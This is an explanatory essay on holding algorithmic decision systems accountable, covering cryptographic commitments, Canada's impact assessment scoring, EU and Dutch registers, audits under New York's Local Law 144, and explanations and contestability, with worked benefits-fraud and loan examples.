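Whoever controls a log can usually edit it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2016) proposes a defence that uses cryptography. One of its techniques, called a commitment, lets an office prove later which rule it had adopted, without publishing the rule at the time.

On 1 January the office puts the model, the cut-off and a long random number into one file. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. In September a judge asks which rule was in force in March. The office hands over the file, and the judge's expert repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the cut-off from 0.56 to 0.60, the result will not match the published string. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches. The random number keeps the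 rule secret in the meantime. Without it, an outsider with a copy of the model could try all hundred two-digit cut-offs and see which one produced the published string.

This proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the office used it. The office must also commit to each claimant's data and score so that the expert can rerun each case. If it picks some claimants at random, it must also commit to the starting number for the draw, or it could repeat the draw until it got the names it wanted. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes logs of this kind that the public can check. The logs combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that every decision followed the same policy without disclosing the policy.

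Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the office announced a rule in advance and applied it consistently. Regularity is weaker than fairness, because an office could commit to adding points for every claimant born abroad, do so all year, and then prove that it had. A commitment also does not show that the recorded earnings were correct. It does let an investigator looking for discrimination be sure she is testing the rule the office applied, and not a cleaned-up version.

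A post on the LSE's blogs goes further, arguing that a computer's decisions can be much easier to review than a team of bureaucrats' because people can inspect a program. That is plausible for the score, but inspecting the program doesn't help anyone review the investigator's decision to uphold the suspension, since the commitment doesn't cover her reasoning.

### Canada's assessment, step by step

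A log helps after something has gone wrong, while an impact assessment is supposed to make an organisation think about possible harm beforehand. Canada's federal government requires an assessment for automated decision systems covered by its directive, and its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes how the current version works.

If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, the directive would apply even though the office's tool only flags claims. This is because the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision.

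At the start of the design phase, the office answers 65 questions about risk, and each answer carries points. The last column below gives invented scores for the fraud tool.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Fraud tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 32 |
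| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The office then answers 41 questions about its steps to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking data quality, keeping an audit trail and offering an appeal. The answers can earn up to 77 points. If the office earns at least 80 per cent of these, or 62 points, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

The resulting percentage determines the impact level. With 61 points for mitigation, the fraud tool scores 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent, and falls in Level III. With 62 points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it falls in Level II. Each level brings its own duties, of which the 2023 text of the directive included these:

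| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published for common results | Given to each person refused | As Level II | As Level II |
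| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The extent of human involvement still depends on the system's impact level.

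That single mitigation point could determine whether software may stop the claimant's payment before anyone reads her file. The office might have earned the point by improving its audit trail, which is worth doing but wouldn't help her pay her rent if the payment stopped.

The scoring has other weaknesses. Data questions can earn more points than impact questions, so a system with the maximum for impact and decision and nothing elsewhere would reach only 36 per cent, or Level II, though a real system that harmful would probably score points in other areas too. It is harder to excuse the instruction that a department should "select the lowest score option" when it doesn't know an answer. If the benefits office couldn't answer risk questions worth six points, its score would fall to 84, or just under 50 per cent, and the tool would drop to Level II.

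Before the system goes live, the office completes the questionnaire again to check that its answers match what the developers built. It publishes the final results in English and French on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, which includes an assessment of the passport programme's facial recognition. From Level II upwards, it must also publish the expert review or a summary before launch, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

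### European assessments and registers

The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, although this duty, like the others for high-risk systems, does not apply until December 2027. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It must also say how people will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how the body will handle complaints. The duty also covers private organisations that provide public services, and companies that score credit applicants or assess risk for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a system to sort CVs is exempt, although that system is also high-risk.

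The assessment produces no score, because the law already classifies the system as high-risk. The benefits office couldn't escape a duty by gaining one more point, but outsiders would find it harder to compare its answers with another office's. The office would have to send the results to a national supervisory authority, so somebody outside it would at least receive them. In 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines with a template, according to a document on the Council of the European Union's website. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the amendments that delayed the Act's duties and adds that the Commission never provided a robust impact assessment of the amendments.

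Since 2021, the Netherlands has had a separate assessment for human rights and algorithms, which officials work through as a structured discussion. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* describes it as one of many competing methods.

A public register lets a claimant find out that a tool exists, which she must know before she can question it. The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template with a short description for the public and a longer section on matters such as the responsible team, the supplier, the data, the role of staff and the risks. Central government departments must use it for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The Dutch national Algorithm Register also includes municipalities, and public bodies have added entries largely voluntarily. Neither register shows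 a claimant her own score or the reason for it, so she would still need the office's log.

### How completely organisations fill them in

Canadian government departments were slow to start submitting algorithmic impact assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board, the tool's designer. *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that there were 22 by August 2024. A Treasury Board official told Kaye that their quality had improved but still varied.

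*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised one completed assessment for its yes-or-no questions, which left no room for elaboration, and found little in it about why the system might fail. The government has since added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. Departments now have less excuse for thin answers, but they can still give them.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on registers. It examined all 409 systems in the federal AI register that Canada published in November 2025. The entries for 24.4 per cent of the systems did not specify the data. Entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's results, and many described error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any uncertainty. The register includes only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations,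 though some of the others may have no such systems. The government assembled this first version from existing documents and called it an early one.

Das and colleagues also classify 86 per cent of the systems as internal, but internal systems may still affect the public. A fraud tool used only by investigators, for example, could be called internal even though its errors would fall on claimants.

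An entry can also be complete and misleading, like Amsterdam's outdated one for Smart Check.

### The paperwork objection

Organisations fill in most of these documents about themselves, and critics worry that they will treat the task as a formality. A 2021 summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, in Bovens's terms, that without a forum a company can write an impact assessment and change nothing about the system.

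*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which popularised these assessments, proposed that public agencies disclose a system, invite comments and then allow a period for due process challenges. Canada adopted the self-assessment and the publication, but its directive sets no fixed period for public comments or challenges.

Defenders can reply that a published assessment gives critics something to test. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the 2018 framework was meant to help affected communities examine agencies' claims about their systems. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Is This Not Enough?*, which compares the Canadian immigration department's assessment of a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, and the expert review of it, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official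 documents emphasised transparency and limited effects, but applicants described long waits that disrupted their lives, a harm the assessment did not adequately capture. Applicants also compared their results to try to work out the criteria.

Reddit posters are not a representative sample of applicants, and their posts can't show that the tool caused any particular delay. But the researchers could identify the omission only because the department had published its claims. Publication helped the applicants much less, as they were still guessing at the criteria.

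In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) ask what organisations do once an assessment has produced evidence. They raise the question in an account of a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. During the assessment, a front-page newspaper article broke news about the pilot. In Canada, the Treasury Board's secretariat oversees departments' compliance and the Board can impose consequences, so departments have a body to answer to, but it is part of the same government.

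## Audits: what they examine and what they find

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard. Unlike most impact assessments, an audit can be conducted by an outsider. But people also use the word when a company checks its own product, pays another firm to check it, or is investigated by a newspaper uninvited. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warned that without clear definitions and standards, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may make bias worse.

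### Who chooses the question

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes a common way of sorting audits by who conducts them. It also helps to know who chose the question, what the auditor could see, and who decides whether to share the findings.

| Audit | Who chooses the question | What the auditor can see | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The organisation | Potentially everything, including old versions and staff | The organisation |
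| Commissioned | The client, or a law that prescribes a test | What the client and its supplier hand over | Usually the client, unless a law requires publication |
| Regulatory | A public authority, within its powers | What the law lets it demand | The authority, within confidentiality rules |
| Adversarial | A journalist, researcher or campaigner | Mostly results, public records and leaks | The auditor |

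An internal team at the benefits office could inspect the fraud tool and discover that irregular earnings raise the score, but the director could shelve its report. A journalist could publish her findings, but she might have to infer the effect of irregular earnings from a few hundred claimants' letters. If the office hired a firm to check only precision, the firm would correctly report no gap in precision between groups A and B, and would have no reason to mention their unequal false positive rates.

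Public authorities have more freedom, but they can only audit tools they know about. New York's State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the New York City government's AI tools in 2026 and noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which ones they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The longer list is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

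### An internal audit from start to finish

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a detailed procedure for internal audits. They observed that outside audits tend to come after a system has harmed people, and that outsiders can rarely examine more than its results. A company's own auditors can study an unfinished model and recommend abandoning it. The paper illustrates the procedure with an imagined consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a tool to screen for child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

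The first of the five stages is scoping. Before testing anything, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it might harm and which principles they will judge it by. The developers supply their product requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors find out who built each part, interview them, and start listing ways the system could fail, a method they borrow from safety engineering. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family, while a missed case could end in a child's death. The smile detector is less dangerous, but it may fail more often for autistic people and for people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs.

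In the third stage, the auditors collect documents, including a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's purpose and its performance for different groups. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors may make the developers write it. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that more than three-quarters of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test the detector on older faces.

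In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, which Raji and colleagues call reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on repairs with the developers and write a report. The company might then go ahead with the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces, but cancel the child abuse screening tool.

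Most of this work takes place away from the model, which is a strength. At the benefits office, auditors could learn from interviews in the mapping stage that payments stop two weeks before an investigator opens the file, which no test of the fraud score would uncover.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that the audit can turn into reputation management. The organisation also supplies the principles. If the benefits office's principles never mention hearing people before stopping their money, its auditors could follow all five stages and find nothing wrong with the suspensions.

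Later auditors therefore looked for standards that the organisation hadn't written itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes checking a system against fixed criteria, and derives a set from New York City's law on hiring tools. The law only requires comparing outcomes between groups, but the framework also requires governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that the comparison isn't rigorous enough without them. The 56 criteria of Gursoy and Kakadiaris serve a similar purpose.

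Fixed criteria make audits easier to compare but give auditors little reason to look for harms that the criteria don't list. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that audits and regulations concentrate on specified uses, such as hiring, and on numerical gaps between groups, while too little attention goes to discovering new harms. The study instead searched for disparities across everyday activities.

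### Ratios and sample sizes

Audits of hiring tools usually report an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out.

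In the benefits example, the audit result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The improved fraud tool flags 250 of the 1,000 people in group A and 125 of the 1,000 in group B, so it flags people in A twice as often. But if the auditor treats going unflagged as the favourable outcome, the rates are 75 and 87.5 per cent, the impact ratio is 0.86, and the tool passes.

Both calculations are correct. The favourable-outcome ratio looks mild because most people in both groups go unflagged. If the tool flagged nobody in B, it could flag one person in five in A and still score exactly 0.8. The four-fifths test on the favourable outcome is therefore close to useless for decisions that burden a minority of people, and an auditor should instead compare how often the burden falls on each group.

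The auditor also needs to know whether a gap could be due to chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two flag rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p is the flag rate for both groups together, 0.1875, and n is the number of people in each group. With 1,000 people per group, z is 0.125 ÷ 0.0175, or about 7.2. Statisticians usually treat values above 1.96 as significant because chance alone would produce them only one time in twenty, so a value of 7.2 practically rules out chance.

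Suppose a small town's office uses the same tool on 40 people from each group and flags 10 in A and 5 in B. The rates are unchanged, but z falls to about 1.4, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The town's auditor can't conclude whether the tool treats the groups differently, though "no significant difference" is easy to misread as meaning that it treats them alike. With these rates, she would need about 75 people per group for z to reach 1.96.

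In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With a million people per group, flag rates of 12.7 and 12.5 per cent would give a z-score above 4, although the gap affects two people in a thousand. Auditors should therefore report the size of a gap and the number of people as well as the test result.

### Matched applications

A difference in outcomes between groups may reflect real differences between their members. A matched-application test rules out this explanation because the auditor copies an application and changes only a detail that suggests the applicant's group, often the name. Researchers have long sent such pairs to human employers, and with software they can test thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

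Suppose an auditor submits 500 pairs of CVs to a program that sorts them, and the two CVs in each pair differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. In 440 pairs, both CVs get the same result. In 40, only the CV with the man's name advances, and in 20, only the one with the woman's name does. If names made no difference, those last 60 pairs should divide roughly evenly. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven a little more than 1 per cent of the time, so the auditor has good evidence that the name matters.

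Language models that screen applicants suit this kind of test because an auditor can give them ordinary CVs. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' gender and race at random, which serves the same purpose as matching pairs. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men lower than comparable applicants. The researchers estimated that, at a given cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. An audit that looked only at women would have missed the lower scores for Black men. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

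A matched test detects only whether a system reacts to the detail that the auditor changed. If the fraud tool doesn't use birthplace, an auditor who changed only the birthplace on a claimant's file would get identical scores for every pair. Group A would still receive twice as many flags, perhaps because more of its members have irregular earnings. The test would miss a seemingly harmless criterion that weighs more heavily on one group, so an auditor needs the group comparison as well.

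### New York's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed audit mandate.

An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year and calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as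 disability law, requires it.

Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends on how the employer uses it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, and the interview and references 30 per cent each, is covered. An employer that weights all three equally may not be. Applicants would notice no difference, and employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

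Local Law 144 does not set a minimum result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 satisfies the law by publishing it, although other discrimination law still applies. The idea was that applicants would avoid biased employers and employers would want to look good.

### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students behave like job seekers. In autumn 2023, the students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results apply less to warehouses or restaurants.

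The study found no audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but this doesn't show that they broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may have ignored its duty, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that its tool isn't covered, or have put the report where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

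Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, but the published results may be a flattering selection. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves and colleagues, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because the daily fine adds up to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. The law thus gives employers a reason to publish good results and hide bad ones.

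### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116. In 53 per cent of these, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. The collection was also larger and ran a year later.

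The more serious problem was that in 83 per cent of audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Excluding these applicants can change the result greatly. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, it would rise to about 1.27.

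Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others in sex and race, 28 per cent of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

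Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law permits test data when an employer has too few real applications, and about 16 per cent of audit reports used such data. In one case, a random-number function generated the scores of fictional applicants, so the scores could show nothing about the tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same product. But one company may interview the top half of applicants and another the top tenth, so a pooled ratio may not be accurate for either.

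For tools that produce scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, argues that it can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men take all of the top 20 places, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0 even though an employer that interviews only the top 20 will see no women.

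Auditors themselves have complained about the rules. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate these audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they describe the problems they met with the required data, the groups covered and the metrics. Their firm has its own, broader auditing method and might gain from stricter rules, but Gerchick and colleagues, who work at universities and a civil liberties organisation, found many of the same faults.

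### Enforcement and the present position

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain, and any complaint has to reach the right office. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

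Under its previous commissioner, the department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over as commissioner early in 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws. The city's Local Law 25 of 2026, published on intro.nyc, requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect municipal employees.

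Employers therefore have more reason to expect an investigation than they did in 2023. A more active department can find employers that failed to post an audit, but Local Law 144 gives it no ground to act against one that posted a terrible result.

### Independence, access and standards

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose customers. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed", even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have kept the failures to themselves, and a reader can't tell which. Wright and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem outside software, with false air-quality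 data coming from both polluting firms and their third-party auditors. A city could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

Even an honest auditor may have too little information. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings, so an auditor may calculate a ratio of 0.7 but be unable to say what caused it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that if an employer never recorded applicants' demographics, even a large set of real applications may not be enough for a statistically significant result without synthetic data. Even with full access, an audit may miss problems because a system may behave differently in use than it did under test. The applicants may change, or staff may use the scores in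 ways the developers didn't expect.

Auditors also interpret the standards differently, even when the law gives a formula. The law defines an impact ratio by comparison with the most selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

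The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of examination, called conformity assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that the system complies. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit and benefits, the provider does this itself, though certain biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. The provider of a fraud tool would therefore conduct something like an internal audit, but against a legal standard and with possible fines for breaches.

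Technical standards are supposed to define what these checks involve, and a system that conforms to an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A provider preparing for December 2027 can learn from it how to organise its checks, but has no recognised European standard for most of what it should check.

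### Whether audits lead to change

Some audits do lead to accountability. Officials suspended both Sweden's benefits model and the Dutch student finance body's algorithm after journalists had examined them. In each case, an outsider chose the question and published the answer, but a public authority also stepped in. People also tend to remember successes like these. In *AI Auditing*, a 2024 survey of audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultancies and others, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that only some produced the accountability they were meant to.

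New York has seen smaller changes. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but avoids them for jobs in the city. Another took down an audit report that showed two ratios below 0.8, and nobody outside the company knows whether it also stopped using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency and that the agency keep them in a public archive. That would at least make it easy to notice when an employer takes a report down.

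Even a good audit that leads to a better system may do little for someone the old system has already harmed. An auditor can show that the system flags innocent people in group A too often, and the office can change its cut-off. But a claimant whose payment has already stopped would still have to show that her earnings were in order, and she can't tell from a ratio calculated over 2,000 people which entry in her file to dispute.

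## Explanations and the means to contest a decision

To get an automated decision changed, a person needs information about her own case and someone who will listen and can act on what she says.

A bank loan is a convenient example because the arithmetic can be simple. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 4 on this formula:

score = 0.5 × months of steady income − 2 × missed payments

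An applicant has had a steady income for six months, and the bank's records show one missed payment. She scores 3 − 2, or 1, and the bank refuses her. But she has never missed a payment, and the record is wrong because a phone company mistakenly reported one of her bills as unpaid.

### From notice to a new decision

The bank first has to tell a loan applicant that software scored her application and that she can challenge the result. It has to do so without being asked, because she can't ask about a score she doesn't know exists. If the letter says only that the bank can't help her at present, she will probably apply to another lender, where the same record may count against her again.

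She also needs to know the reasons for the decision. If the letter mentions her short period of steady income and a missed payment, she knows what to look into. Without reasons, she can only insist that she is careful with money, which gives a reviewer nothing to check.

To disprove the missed payment, she first needs to see the entry. Once she knows the company and the date, she can find the bank statement that shows she paid. Without those details, she would have to prove that she has never missed a payment to anyone.

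Her challenge then has to reach someone who can change the outcome. If the statement goes to a call centre whose staff can only read the refusal back to her, nobody there can decide her case, even though it is a good one.

Finally, the bank has to correct the record and make a new decision, because she gains nothing from the correction unless the bank scores her again. A fair challenge can succeed on the facts without changing the outcome. Here the new score is 3, so the bank will still refuse her, but she is now two months away from a loan instead of six.

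Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, lists legibility, contestability and redress as separate requirements because an organisation can meet one and fail another. A grandmother renewing her passport through an AI interface, to use Alglave's example, might understand exactly how far her application has got but have no practical way to challenge a rejection.

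### Three kinds of explanation

The bank could explain its system, its decision about this applicant, or what would change that decision.

| What it explains | What the bank might write | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The system | "We count steady income and missed payments. One missed payment cancels out four months of income." | Argue that the rule is unfair |
| The decision | "Your income earned 3 points and a missed payment cost you 2. You needed 4." | Notice a wrong fact |
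| What would change it | "With six more months of steady income, you would qualify." | Plan her next application |

Researchers call an explanation of the whole system global and an explanation of one case local. With a formula this short, the bank can write either by hand. A large neural network is too complicated for that, so lenders use separate programs to explain it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives examples of what these programs report. One kind estimates how much each detail contributed, for instance that being 55 accounted for 40 per cent of a rejection. Another reports that the bank would have approved the same application from someone aged 50 or younger. A third looks for something the applicant can do, such as cancelling her credit cards, since she can't change her age.

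American law has long required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A letter giving such reasons would probably have mentioned the missed payment, and the applicant would have spotted the mistake at once.

### Advice and grounds for challenge

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. There are usually many such changes, so somebody has to choose which one to report. For a person planning her next application, the useful choice is the easiest change she could make that would alter the outcome.

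The easiest change is hard to define, because staying in the same job for another six months may be no trouble for one applicant but may force another to give up a place at university. Changes also affect one another, as Huang and Grote point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). If a bank advised people to earn more, they might look for better-paid jobs, and a new job could reset their months of steady income to zero.

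In the example, the easiest feasible change is six more months of steady income, which would add 3 points and bring the score to 4. This advice describes the formula correctly, but it leaves out the missed payment because nobody can go back and pay an old bill on time. Since her true score is 3, she needs only two more months, and following the advice would make her wait four months longer than necessary. The mistake would matter even more if she had eight months of steady income. Her recorded score would then be 2 and her true score 4, so the bank should lend to her now, but it would tell her to wait another four months.

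Huang and Grote use "recourse" for advice that helps a person obtain a better decision in future. Such advice assumes that the bank's original decision was right. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it was wrong and wants it changed. She often needs to know about factors she can't alter, such as her payment history, race or age, which recourse leaves out for good reason. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

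Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error if it mentioned the ratio, since she could work out that hers was already low enough, but it might just as easily mention something else. They recommend a simpler solution, in which the bank shows applicants the data it holds about them and asks them to confirm that the data are correct.

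Counterfactuals are more useful to someone who suspects discrimination. If a hiring program would have invited an applicant to an interview had he been white and all his other details the same, he has strong grounds to demand a review, even if another year's experience would also have got him the interview. But someone has to run that test, and changing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. A program might still reject a black woman if the tester changes only her race or only her sex, but accept her if the tester changes both. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which results to report can also leave out the embarrassing ones, a practice the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

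### Whether common methods reveal a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that, for three popular explanation methods, a conflict between an explanation and a person's common sense doesn't show that the model is wrong about her. Even if her common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases similar to hers. Many researchers have hoped that people could detect errors by making this comparison.

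Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation: it would have approved her if she had earned €10 more a month. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the bank has made a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the person who earns €10 more rather than rejecting her.

A method called LIME gives even weaker evidence. It makes small changes to her application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might suggest that asking for a larger loan improves her chances. If that is as absurd as it seems, some of the model's estimates for similar applications must be wrong, though perhaps by too little to change any decision. For Anchors, which looks for a few details that practically settle the outcome, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a clash again proves only that the model decides some similar application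 wrongly.

A bank could accept all this and still stand by its refusal, because most models are wrong somewhere. But the applicant may still have enough evidence to ask for a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision, and a strange explanation could sometimes meet the lower standard.

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence should lead to reversal. One is evidence that a wrong fact about the person changed the outcome, like the missed payment of the applicant with eight months of income. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered. For example, a student whose work software flags as cheating could produce her drafts and notes.

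The remaining kind is disagreement between models that perform about equally well. Developers can usually train many such models, and their choice among them may depend on something as arbitrary as a random starting number. Suppose seven of ten such models refuse an applicant and three approve her. Three are wrong if she should be refused and seven if she should be approved, so a bank with no good reason to prefer its own model had at least a 30 per cent chance of choosing one that misjudges her.

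Reversing a decision is clearly right when a wrong fact changed the outcome. A seven-to-three split seems too weak to justify reversal, and is a better reason to review the application carefully than to approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the bank wants an accurate decision as much as the applicant does, and they acknowledge that many real disputes are more hostile.

Both 2026 papers argue from definitions and invented or well-known cases. They show what explanations can't establish in principle, but not how often real applicants overlook a mistake.

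Both papers also propose, as part of the remedy, letting people enter different details into the model and see how the result changes. The loan applicant could enter zero missed payments and see her score rise. Huang and Grote would limit the number of attempts, partly for privacy, and provide a case worker who knows what to try. They mention Kyle Behm, an American whose rejections for low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. He knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised it was relevant to the test.

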